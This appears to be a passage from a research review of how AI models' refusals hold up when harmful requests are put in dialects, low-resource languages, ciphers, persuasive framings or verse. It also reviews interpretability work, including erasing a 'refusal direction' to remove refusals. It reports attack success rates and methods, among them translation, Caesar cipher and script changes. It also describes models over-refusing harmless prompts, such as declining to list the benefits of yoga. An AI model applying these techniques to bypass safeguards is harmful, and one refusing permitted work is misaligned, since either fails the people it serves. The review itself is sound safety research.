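| Dialect | One instruction in each dialect, followed by a fragment in standard English | Whole prompts by native speakers, in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects |
| Models | Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B | Seven, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus |
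| Labels | List of refusal phrases, with a check by hand | GPT-5.2 as judge, with a partial check by hand |
| Main measure | Refusal rate | Share of unsafe answers |

Haq and Saldías used 2,219 sentence fragments about gender, race, politics and religion. They compared instructions in dialect with instructions in standard English, some of which also described the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man. Qwen refused nothing, so all the findings on refusal come from Gemma.

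| Instruction | Gemma's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 4.5% |
| African American English | 5.4% |
| Singlish | 0.8% |
| Standard English, Singaporean man | 18.8% |
| Standard English, White man | 20.7% |
| Standard English, Black man | 28.9% |

When users did not state their identity, Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in standard English, so the dialect itself did not lower refusal. The large fall that Haq and Saldías describe comes from comparing dialect prompts with prompts in which users stated their identity. Their statistical analysis also grouped the plain standard English instruction with the two dialects, so much of the apparent effect of dialect comes from leaving out the personal description. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate than plain standard English. Haq and Saldías used one instruction per dialect,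 which they wrote with help from a language model, so some other detail of the Singlish instruction could explain its lower rate.

Most of these "refusals" also had little to do with safety. In 1,705 of the 1,743 cases (98%), Gemma gave a reply such as a request for the full prompt, which is a fairly natural response when the prompt is half a sentence. It declined outright only 38 times, including five times for the plain instruction, three for African American English and two for Singlish. The study does give good evidence of a different problem. Changing one word of the description from "White" to "Black" raised the rate of unhelpful replies from 20.7% to 28.9%.

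The researchers also found that completions of prompts in dialect were more negative about their subjects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference from plain standard English was 0.016 for Singlish and 0.006 for African American English. Effects this small only weakly support the claim that dialect speakers receive information that is much less filtered.

Zaghouani and colleagues tested models on 500 harmful prompts about subjects such as fraud, self-harm and harassment. They drew these from a collection of 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and the Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan dialects. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% for FANAR-v2, a model specialized in Arabic.

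These rates are probably too low. A human annotator relabelled 242 answers and agreed with the judge on only 77.7% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.44), and the judge's errors were more often missed unsafe answers than false alarms. The true rates are hard to estimate from this check because the sample must have contained an unusually large share of doubtful cases. The agreement figures imply that the judge had marked at least about 14% of the relabelled answers as unsafe, compared with 1.7% of all the answers.

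The results also provide little evidence about dialect in particular. About half of the harmful prompts in the full collection are in Modern Standard Arabic, and Zaghouani and colleagues give no separate rates of unsafe answers for the dialects. An effect confined to Moroccan Arabic, for example, could be undetectable in the overall rate.

Some evidence suggests that results differ between dialects. The researchers trained a separate filter to recognize unsafe prompts and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the filter misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones. It scored at least 0.95 for Modern Standard Arabic and four of the dialects, but 0.85 for Moroccan. A shortage of Moroccan examples in the collection does not easily explain the lower score, because there were more than twice as many as for Algerian. The researchers suspect that the filter had seen too little North African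 Arabic in pretraining, but Algerian is also North African and scored 0.95, which counts somewhat against this.

Measuring how dialect affects refusal requires making the same harmful requests in both a dialect and the standard language. Neither study did this, but Xu did, using plain translations into Shanghainese and Cantonese, and found no clear increase in unsafe answers.

### Low-resource languages in 2023

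A low-resource language has little digital text for training, even if it has many speakers. The best-known evidence that such languages weaken refusal comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* by Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023). They translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and had people label the replies.

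| Language | Unsafe (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) | Unsafe share of clear replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 49 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 76 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 47 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 86 |

The headline ASR of 79% is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered unsafely in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. It is a reasonable measure of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but the average for each language alone was only 35%. Rates were much lower in languages with more training data, from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali.

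The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 answered unsafely when it understood the request. In Hmong the estimate is 86%, but about two thirds of all its replies were unclear. In some of these GPT-4 only identified the language or translated the request, and in others it misread a word, such as taking a computer "script" for a theatre script. A successor that read Hmong well but had no better safety training in it could therefore have been much more dangerous than GPT-4.

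The estimate is rough because Google Translate may have caused some of the confusion. Yong and colleagues also counted a reply as a refusal if the model said that it did not understand the language, so the refusal rates include some failures of comprehension. But the difference between Zulu and English is far too large for these problems to explain, and it is the strongest evidence here that refusal can fail to carry over into a language that a model understands fairly well. The result comes from a 2023 model, however, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

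### African languages in newer models

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each of four West African languages. The refusal rate was about 90% in English but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. Faruna attributes the lower rates to safety training that covers these languages poorly.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of language, because the English requests were direct and the others had cultural or historical framings. Given how much framing mattered in Xu's experiment, framing could explain much or all of the difference. Faruna writes that Gemini also refused framed requests in English at high rates, but gives no figures.

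The method of counting refusals adds to the uncertainty. It searched for English refusal phrases, so it could count Gemini's polite refusals in Yoruba as compliance. It also counted most replies under 20 words as refusals, even harmful ones. Zaghouani and colleagues found that the same model gave unsafe answers to only 2% of harmful prompts in Arabic. Arabic has far more training data than Igala, but the studies also used different prompts and labelled answers differently, so language may not be the main reason for the difference.

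Faruna's measure of lost refusal also contains a smaller error. The measure is defined as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the other language to the rate in English. For Igala this gives 0.61, but the reported value is 0.55, which is the difference between the English rate of 90% and the Igala rate of 35%.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using the same prompts in English and in ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Amharic. A language model wrote harmful and harmless prompts about realistic local situations, and native speakers reviewed the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers for safety from 0 to 100. The score covers both how models handle harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones, so it is not an ASR.

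| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in safety between English and the African languages was 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The strongest models of 2026 seem to keep most of their safe behaviour in these languages, at least when prompts don't use a framing designed to defeat refusal. OpenAI made both the judge and the highest-scoring model, which could have raised that model's score. This is unlikely to explain the narrow gap, because the same judge also scored the English answers.

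For all ten models in this comparison, language quality fell further than safety did. Azime and colleagues often saw models fail to help with a harmful request only because the reply was broken or incomplete, which they call incidental non-assistance. Counting such replies as refusals makes a weak model look safe. An existing multilingual refusal detector that did not cover African languages had an F1 below 0.70 on the benchmark, while one that the team trained on African-language examples exceeded 0.90.

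### A perfect refusal rate in Hausa

The clearest example of a misleading refusal rate comes from Hausa, which has more than 200 million speakers, mainly in West Africa. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, October 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 500 harmful Hausa prompts. Google's Gemini judged every answer safe, so the model had a refusal rate of 100%.

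Gemini also rated 96.2% of the answers as low in language quality and 0.4% as high. When a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, the model rambled about the shop but did not refuse. In terms of the two-rate model, the language model's comprehension rate in Hausa was very low, and the test recorded nearly every failure to understand as a refusal. A version that could write fluent Hausa might have been much less safe with the same safety training.

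The researchers then trained the model on examples of safe answers in Hausa, machine-translated from an English safety dataset. People had corrected 3,000 of the translations but not the other 7,000. The researchers compared training on the corrected examples alone with training on all 10,000. Some versions were then further trained with preference tuning. The researchers also tested each version on 200 harmless Hausa prompts to measure over-refusal.

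| Version | Refusal rate on harmful prompts (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness score on harmless prompts (%) | Language quality on harmful prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Corrected examples | 100 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| All examples | 100 | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Corrected examples, then preference tuning | 100 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| All examples, then preference tuning | 100 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

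The refusal rate was 100% for every version, so it cannot show whether training improved anything. The other measures suggest that training on example answers taught the model to write better refusals, but also to decline many more harmless prompts. Adding the uncorrected translations reduced over-refusal and improved language quality, which suggests that imperfect examples can be useful when good ones are scarce. Because the team did not compare equal amounts of corrected and uncorrected text, the experiment cannot show how much the corrections helped.

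In Lemofouet and colleagues' experiment, preference tuning may have undone most of the model's earlier training. After it, all the scores returned almost exactly to those of the original model. The preference-tuned model also answered one harmful prompt almost identically to the original, and both models replied in Chinese to a harmless question in Hausa. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' own conclusion, that preference tuning taught the model more precisely when to refuse but made its Hausa worse. Over-refusal probably fell because the model had gone back to writing poor answers, rather than because it had learned to recognize harmless requests.

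The figures for harmless prompts need particular caution. The helpfulness score gives full credit for a helpful answer, half for a partly helpful one and none for a refusal. The original model refused 9.6% of prompts, so it should have scored at least 45%, but it scored 25.6%. The team must have counted refusals differently for the two measures, or made an error.

A wrong answer could also get a good rating. One test question asked about dahu, a Hausa food made from millet. The version trained on all the examples replied fluently that dahu was an organization that looks after animals, and Gemini rated this answer helpful and high in quality. The training may have improved the model's Hausa style more than its understanding.

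Azime and colleagues had more encouraging results when they trained two small models, Tiny Aya Earth and AfriqueQwen, on prompts and suitable replies in several African languages. AfriqueQwen had already had extra training in African languages. Both models then gave fewer unsafe and badly written replies, and more proper refusals or redirections. The researchers also taught the models to label each prompt as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before replying. This helped Tiny Aya Earth but made AfriqueQwen's replies worse, even in English.

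## Ciphers compared with milder changes of wording

A cipher is the most extreme style shift, because it keeps the request exactly but leaves no familiar word. The harmless question "How long should bread dough rise?" might become "Ipx mpoh tipvme csfbe epvhi sjtf?", and nobody can judge whether that is harmless before decoding it.

Verse has the opposite problem, as the bread poem showed: the model can usually read the words, but the request may have changed.

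### From decoding to answering

A model has to do four things to answer the enciphered question, and each can go wrong.

| Step | With the dough question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | Recover the original sentence | The result is nonsense, or a guess such as "rest" for "rise" |
| Recognize | Treat the sentence as a question about baking | The model discusses the odd letters or another subject |
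| Decide | Choose to answer | The model refuses because coded text looks suspicious |
| Answer | Give a time, in code if the prompt asks for it | The coded reply is garbled or runs out of room |

If the request is harmful, the model's failure at any of these steps can prevent an unsafe answer. Safety training is meant to work at the third step, by making the model refuse because the request is harmful.

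Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, measured whether models could decode a request separately from how they replied to it. The study used mild codes: Arabic in Latin letters, Hindi in a fixed Latin spelling, and English with digits replacing some letters. Ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, received 200 AdvBench requests in each form. Average refusal rates fell from 93% to 25% for Arabic, from 93% to 32% for Hindi and from 98% to 48% for English. But more than half of the replies to the rewritten requests were off topic, and no model gave specific harmful content in more than 4.5% of its replies to any rewritten form.

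The models could often work out what the requests meant. Bin Safi showed them each rewritten request beside four similar meanings and recorded which one they rated most likely. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 78.5% of trials with Arabic in Latin letters, yet it refused only 5% of those requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script. Choosing among four options is easier than reading unaided, and the model's score fell to 56.5% when the options were in English. Much of the failure still seems to come after decoding, when the model has to treat the text as a request. Asking models to decode the request before replying raised refusal in 11 of 15 combinations of model and code, probably because their safety training covered the decoded text.

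### How well models decode

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models decode text with no harmful content. The researchers enciphered 262 invented private records in nine ways to make 2,358 problems. Each model was given three examples of plain text with its coded version, and had to infer the rule and decode a new record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, decoding 45.1% of the records correctly, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 40.6%. Twelve of the 16 models in the main results scored below 15%. Claude solved 83% of the problems in a simple letter-shift cipher but only 2% in one where a keyword keeps changing the shift.

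The scoring counted an answer as wrong if it had even one wrong character. A model that got each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would decode only about 26% of texts of average length (134 characters) without a mistake. It would still understand nearly all of them, so the scores understate comprehension.

Models also guessed words from context. When Li and colleagues added noise to 40 unusually predictable texts, Claude's score on them fell from 59.2% to 25.1%. Some models had trouble identifying the cipher. Naming the cipher in the prompt raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 31.8 points, but Claude's by only 5.3 points.

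By late 2026, the leading models could read standard computer encodings almost perfectly. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal. Current models can also break some weak ciphers. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a published scheme from its source code and reimplemented a known attack on it.

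Current models can still fail to read unfamiliar ciphers. *Rashid* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.1 could decipher text without being told the rule or the language. Its output scored under 5 out of 100 for overlap with the original, close to random. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (2026) reports that enciphering text in 127 languages cut the share that Google's Gemma 4 could identify from 64% to zero. GPT-5.6 Luna still identified 3% to 4%. Both tasks are harder than reading English in a well-known code, so a current model's comprehension rate may be close to 100% for one encoding and close to zero for another.

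### The same requests in 20 forms

The broadest comparison of ciphers with milder changes is *SORRY-Bench* (2024), by Xie, Qi and colleagues. They collected 440 requests, ten on each of 44 subjects, and phrased them all as plain instructions. They then produced 20 versions of every request, or 8,800 in all:

- six writing styles, including slang, uncommon dialects and technical terms
- five persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic or authority
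- four encodings: number codes for characters, Morse code, and two ciphers that replace letters, known as Caesar and Atbash
- five translations, into Malayalam, Tamil, Marathi, Chinese and French.

GPT-4 wrote the versions in the first two groups, so the "uncommon dialects" are a model's imitations, not written by native speakers. For the encodings, the researchers also included examples in the prompt to teach the tested model the code, and told it to reply in the same code. They decoded each reply before a judge model evaluated it.

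The results are compliance rates, the share of requests that received substantial, direct help. Some of the subjects, such as legal advice, are fairly mild, so a compliance rate is not the same as an attack success rate. The judge agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but the rules counted nonsensical replies as refusals.

Xie and colleagues tested 56 models on the plain requests and eight of those models, from 2023 and 2024, on all 20 versions. The table gives the average change in compliance within each group, in percentage points. It leaves out Chinese and French, which changed compliance by at most 15 points and usually by less than 10.

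| Model | Plain requests (%) | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | +10 | +60 | −6 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | +5 | +52 | −15 | +21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | +4 | +31 | −21 | +33 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 | +6 | +36 | −34 | +27 |
| Gemma 7B | 18 | +3 | +60 | −18 | +57 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35 | +3 | +36 | −33 | −23 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | +4 | +16 | −67 | −45 |
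| OpenChat 3.5 | 68 | +6 | +14 | −68 | −39 |

Writing styles had small effects on average, but some had larger ones. Technical terms raised compliance in every model, by 8 to 19 points. In GPT-4o, slang raised it by 12 points and dialect by 14, but slang lowered it by 11 points in Mistral 7B. Phrasing the request as a question lowered compliance slightly in most models. With 440 requests per version, a change of a few points could be due to chance.

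Encoding the requests nearly eliminated compliance in every model except GPT-4o. Mistral 7B, for example, complied with 67% of the plain requests but at most 2% of the encoded ones. Xie and colleagues found that most models could not understand or carry out the encoded requests and often replied with nonsense.

GPT-4o's compliance rose from 30% to 42% with number codes and to 46% with the Caesar cipher, but fell to 10% with Morse code and to zero with Atbash. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues had already reported in 2023 that GPT-4 would answer harmful requests written in cipher.

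### Comparing compliance with decoding

SORRY-Bench did not measure how well GPT-4o could read each code. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o to decode 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful requests in each code.

| Encoding | Harmless texts decoded exactly | Harmful requests decoded exactly | Compliance in SORRY-Bench |
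|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 90% | 76% | 46% |
| Morse | 86% | 86% | 10% |
| Atbash | 17% | 4% | 0% |

The Caesar and Atbash results fit the two-rate model. If GPT-4o understood 76% of the SORRY-Bench requests in the Caesar cipher, it complied with about 60% of those, twice its rate for plain requests. It couldn't read the requests in Atbash, so it could hardly comply with them. These estimates are rough because the two studies used different requests and Maskey and colleagues asked only for the decoded text, not for an answer in code.

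Morse does not fit so well, since GPT-4o could read it but rarely complied. The model may have had trouble writing its answers in Morse. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that text in Morse takes 6.9 times as many tokens as plain text. SORRY-Bench limited replies to 1,024 tokens, so a reply in Morse could hold only the equivalent of about 150 tokens of plain text. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because number codes also make replies much longer, and compliance rose with those. GPT-4o may also have made more errors when writing Morse, or refused more often.

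The Caesar cipher may not be the only cause of the rise in compliance, because the prompt also told the model to work in code. Wei and colleagues also found their largest effect when the model had to answer in code. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 2026) put the same kind of instructions around ordinary text to separate their effect from that of the altered characters. They measured how much more often four small open models refused harmful requests than harmless ones. This gap shrank when the requests were encoded, because of the instructions in two of the models and the altered characters in a third.

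A model can refuse requests that it cannot read. In the same study, Mistral 7B could not decode text in a special mathematical typeface, and it refused all 100 harmful and all 100 harmless requests written that way.

### The models of 2026

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for all 20 SORRY-Bench versions on 17 model configurations. The table gives average compliance for some of them.

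| Model | Plain (%) | Writing styles (%) | Persuasion (%) | Encodings (%) | Translations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.0 | 19.3 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 45.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 47.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.6 | 39.0 | 88.0 | 1.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 58.6 | 61.9 | 97.1 | 0.9 | 32.6 |

Writing styles barely changed average compliance for the three leading models. GPT-5.5 was most vulnerable to slang, which raised its compliance to 26.1%. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to appeals to logic, with compliance of about 58%. Much of this compliance may involve mild requests or partial help. When Latif and colleagues had another judge label the three models' answers to the plain requests, it labeled only 3.4% to 5.5% of them unsafe.

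The low figures for encodings are hard to interpret because the software decoded every reply, including any written in plain English. Decoding plain English turns it into nonsense, which counts as non-compliance. The 0.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 could therefore reflect proper refusals, failed attempts at the code, and harmful answers in plain English. Poor comprehension alone probably explains the figures for most of the 2024 models, but it is unlikely to explain this one, because current Claude models can read at least some standard encodings.

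Translation scores have a similar weakness, because the team translated only the first 3,000 characters of each reply back into English. Some of the results for plain requests may come from runs with different settings, so a difference of one or two points between plain and restyled requests means little.

### Whether risk peaks between plain text and unreadable code

The two-rate model predicts that risk can be highest for text that is unusual but still readable. GPT-4o's results roughly fit this prediction. It complied with 30% of plain requests, 42% to 49% of those in slang, dialect or technical terms, 46% of those in the Caesar cipher, and none of those in Atbash, which it could rarely read.

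Results in low-resource languages also support this. In Malayalam, compliance rose by 55 points in Gemma 7B and fell by 58 points in Mistral 7B. The simplest explanation is that Gemma understood many of the requests without refusing them, whereas Mistral could not follow them. Mistral also had more room to fall, because it had complied with most of the plain requests. GPT-4o's compliance changed by only 4 points, which suggests that its safety training carried over to Malayalam. A language can therefore fall in the risky middle range, where a model understands a request but doesn't refuse it, for one model and outside that range for another.

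This is moderate evidence for a peak in some 2024 models, but it doesn't establish a general curve. SORRY-Bench doesn't rank slang, Morse and Malayalam by strangeness, so anyone could produce a peak by ordering the versions after seeing the results. The benchmark also didn't measure how well models understood the same requests. The three leading models of 2026 show at most a slight rise for writing styles, and their low compliance with encoded requests may come from refusals or from the scoring. For agents that follow written instructions, *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026) reports that a harder cipher raised attack success in three of eight recent models and lowered it in the other five.

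The results for persuasion also suggest that risk doesn't depend only on how unusual the wording is. Persuasion kept the requests in readable modern English, but it raised compliance in GPT-4o more than any writing style or cipher did, and it had the largest effect in both 2026 Claude models. None of SORRY-Bench's 20 versions was in verse or archaic English, so its results can't show how those styles would compare.

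## What happens inside the model

A test that records only requests and replies can't show whether the model failed to detect the harm in a poem or detected it and answered anyway. With open models, researchers can try to distinguish these cases by recording and changing the internal calculations. Only one such study appears to deal with verse and none with archaic English, so much of the evidence comes from translated requests and other rewording.

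### Taking poems apart

Sorokoletova and colleagues took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests from their tests of Qwen3-14B, which had answered nearly half of the poems unsafely. They removed one poetic device at a time from poems that had drawn unsafe answers, added one at a time to prose requests that the model had refused, and checked whether the safety label on the answer changed. The devices included sound patterns, vocabulary, word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and imagery.

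On average, editing one device changed the label in about 16% of cases, in both directions. Removing rhyme moved 5 of the 30 poems toward refusal. When the team added rhyme to the 30 prose requests, 7 began to draw unsafe answers. The team traced this to the milder synonyms it had substituted for alarming words to make the lines rhyme, not to the rhyme itself.

They then tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. This changed the labels consistently, while substituting fairly neutral terms did not, as the trigger-word explanation predicts. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed.

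Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers result from accumulated stylistic irregularities together with the loss of explicit words, rather than from any single device. In their main example, the model still gave an unsafe answer after they had removed several metrical devices from a poem, and it refused only once almost nothing poetic was left. But removing the last of the poetry also removes the metaphors that stood in for explicit words, so the evidence for accumulated irregularities is weaker than the evidence for vocabulary.

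The samples are also small. For 5 changes in 30, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 34%, and for 7 in 30 from about 12% to 41%. The team reports no control in which they reworded the poems but kept every poetic device. Any rewording can change a model's reply. Because the poems first drew unsafe answers and the prose requests first drew refusals, every chance change would have looked like an effect of the device.

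### Attention to verse and to harm

The same team also examined attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it writes each new one. A model processes text in stages called layers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information the head takes from it. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each.

Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded these weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens of each reply. At each layer, they kept only the largest weight any head gave to a token. They then averaged these weights separately for each combination of three stages of the reply, four groups of layers and six kinds of token in the prompt: figurative language, the harmful request itself, background, technical terms, function words such as "the", and punctuation. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 features for each prompt. One feature,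 for example, is the average attention from the sixth and seventh layers to figurative language early in the reply.

The team used these features to train linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₇₂f₇₂

Here each f is a feature, each w is its weight and b is a constant. A high score means one answer, such as "verse", and a low score means the other. If the probe predicts well on prompts it wasn't trained on, the features contain information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

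| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the prompt is verse or prose | 98.5% | About 50% |
| Whether the answer to a prose prompt is safe | 67.3% | 50% |
| Whether the answer to a poem is safe | 65.8% | About 53% |

More flexible classifiers scored between 60% and 67% on safety, so the linear probe's simplicity did not limit its score. The team concludes that the model recognizes poetic form and processes verse in a distinctive way, largely separate from whatever detects harmful content.

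The probe's accuracy on verse and prose may reflect little more than differences in length and line breaks. Punctuation was the strongest cue, and the team counted line breaks as punctuation. The poems were also much longer than the prose. Each attention head divides a fixed total of attention among tokens, so a token in a longer prompt usually gets less, and averaging over tokens does not correct for this.

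The low accuracy on safety is also hard to interpret. A person can usually see whether a model is refusing or complying by the time it has written 50 tokens. If the probe often failed to distinguish the two, the 72 averages must have left out much of the relevant information. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model detects harm. Sorokoletova and colleagues suspect that the important calculations happen partly outside attention, in components they didn't examine.

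They also tested only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) suggests this could matter. In the reasoning models it covers, both the internal state and the written reasoning contributed to refusal, and changing the internal state had less effect when the reasoning stayed the same. A model that reasons before answering might restate a poem's request in plain words and then refuse it, or its reasoning might lead it to treat the poem as harmless.

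### The refusal direction

Other researchers study the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and updates. The list at a particular token and layer is called an activation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared activations for harmful and harmless requests by subtracting one average from the other:

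r = (mean activation for harmful requests) − (mean activation for harmless requests)

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, averaging (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r = (4, 0), so the two kinds of request differ only in the first number. The higher that number is for a new request, the more the request resembles the harmful ones.

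Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind to calculate a candidate direction at every layer for each of the formatting tokens that follow the user's message. They then used another 32 requests of each kind to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best with little other effect on the model.

The difference between averages might only reflect harmful wording, so the team tested whether the direction affects refusal. When they erased it from the activations, which in the example means setting the first number to zero, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful requests. When they added it to the activations for harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Both results held across 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

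The direction is only part of the refusal mechanism in at least one model. With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one, which includes safety guidelines.

Later research has complicated the idea of a single direction without overturning it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and those where the model lacks an ability, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often models refused. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that parts of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 9B affect the kind of refusal. Strengthening one part made the model refuse harmless questions as dangerous, including one about learning Spanish, while strengthening another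 made it reply that a language model can't personally learn things. Each change produced refusals to only 7 or 8 of 50 harmless questions. Researchers still use the subtraction method on newer models, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies it to Qwen3-8B.

### One direction in many languages

If refusal depends on a direction found using English requests, that direction might not work in other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* by translating harmful and harmless requests into 13 other languages. They first measured how often models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. They also used a silhouette score to measure how clearly the activations for harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the groups are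 compact and far apart.

| Model | Compliance in English, German and Yoruba (%) | Separation in English, German and Yoruba |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9, 3.5, 82.9 | 0.50, 0.22, 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6, 13.5, 74.0 | 0.39, 0.24, 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4, 1.4, 56.6 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.23 |

Erasing the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai requests worked about as well. Even in Yoruba, where refusal was already weak, erasing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance from 57% to 87%. Adding it lowered compliance from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, and to zero in most other languages. So the refusal mechanism still partly works in Yoruba, but most harmful requests in the language do not trigger it.

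Wang and colleagues think this happens because a model that does not clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones in some language produces only a weak signal along the refusal direction. Their separation scores only partly support this explanation. Separation was best in English in all three models, but in Llama and Qwen it was better in Yoruba than in German, even though those models refused most German requests and few Yoruba ones.

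Refusal may depend more on how far the activations lie along the refusal direction than on the gap between harmful and harmless requests. In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is above 3. If harmful requests in some language average 2 and harmless ones average 0, the two groups may be well separated, but the model will still answer most of the harmful requests.

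Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, describe refusal as having a threshold, so that a model refuses only when its activation moves far enough along a refusal direction. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 18 languages, using 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure and length. In most of the languages, linear probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. This was true even in Swahili, in which Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests. The model apparently had information about the harm, but it did not move the activation far enough to cause a refusal.

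In Yoruba and Zulu, by contrast, the probes' accuracy was close to chance in the later layers, which suggests that the models largely no longer represented whether a request was harmful. Wang and colleagues' moderate separation scores for Yoruba seem to conflict with this, possibly because their harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and so differed in subject and style as well as in harm. *Minionese* used matched pairs, which are a stricter test.

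Ifebi and colleagues counted any reply that was not a refusal and passed a basic check of language and length as a successful attack, so some of their high rates may include confused answers. They found that rewriting a translation in another script could defeat refusal even in languages with plenty of training data. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 99% of harmful requests in Korean written in Latin letters. They believe the change of script destroys the model's representation of harm, but this remains a hypothesis because their main internal measurements come from ordinary translations.

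### Recognizing harm without refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models represent the two separately. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with formatting tokens added after the request.

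At the end of the request, the model's activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. A harmful request that the model went on to answer could therefore fall in the harmful group at the first point and in the accepted group at the second.

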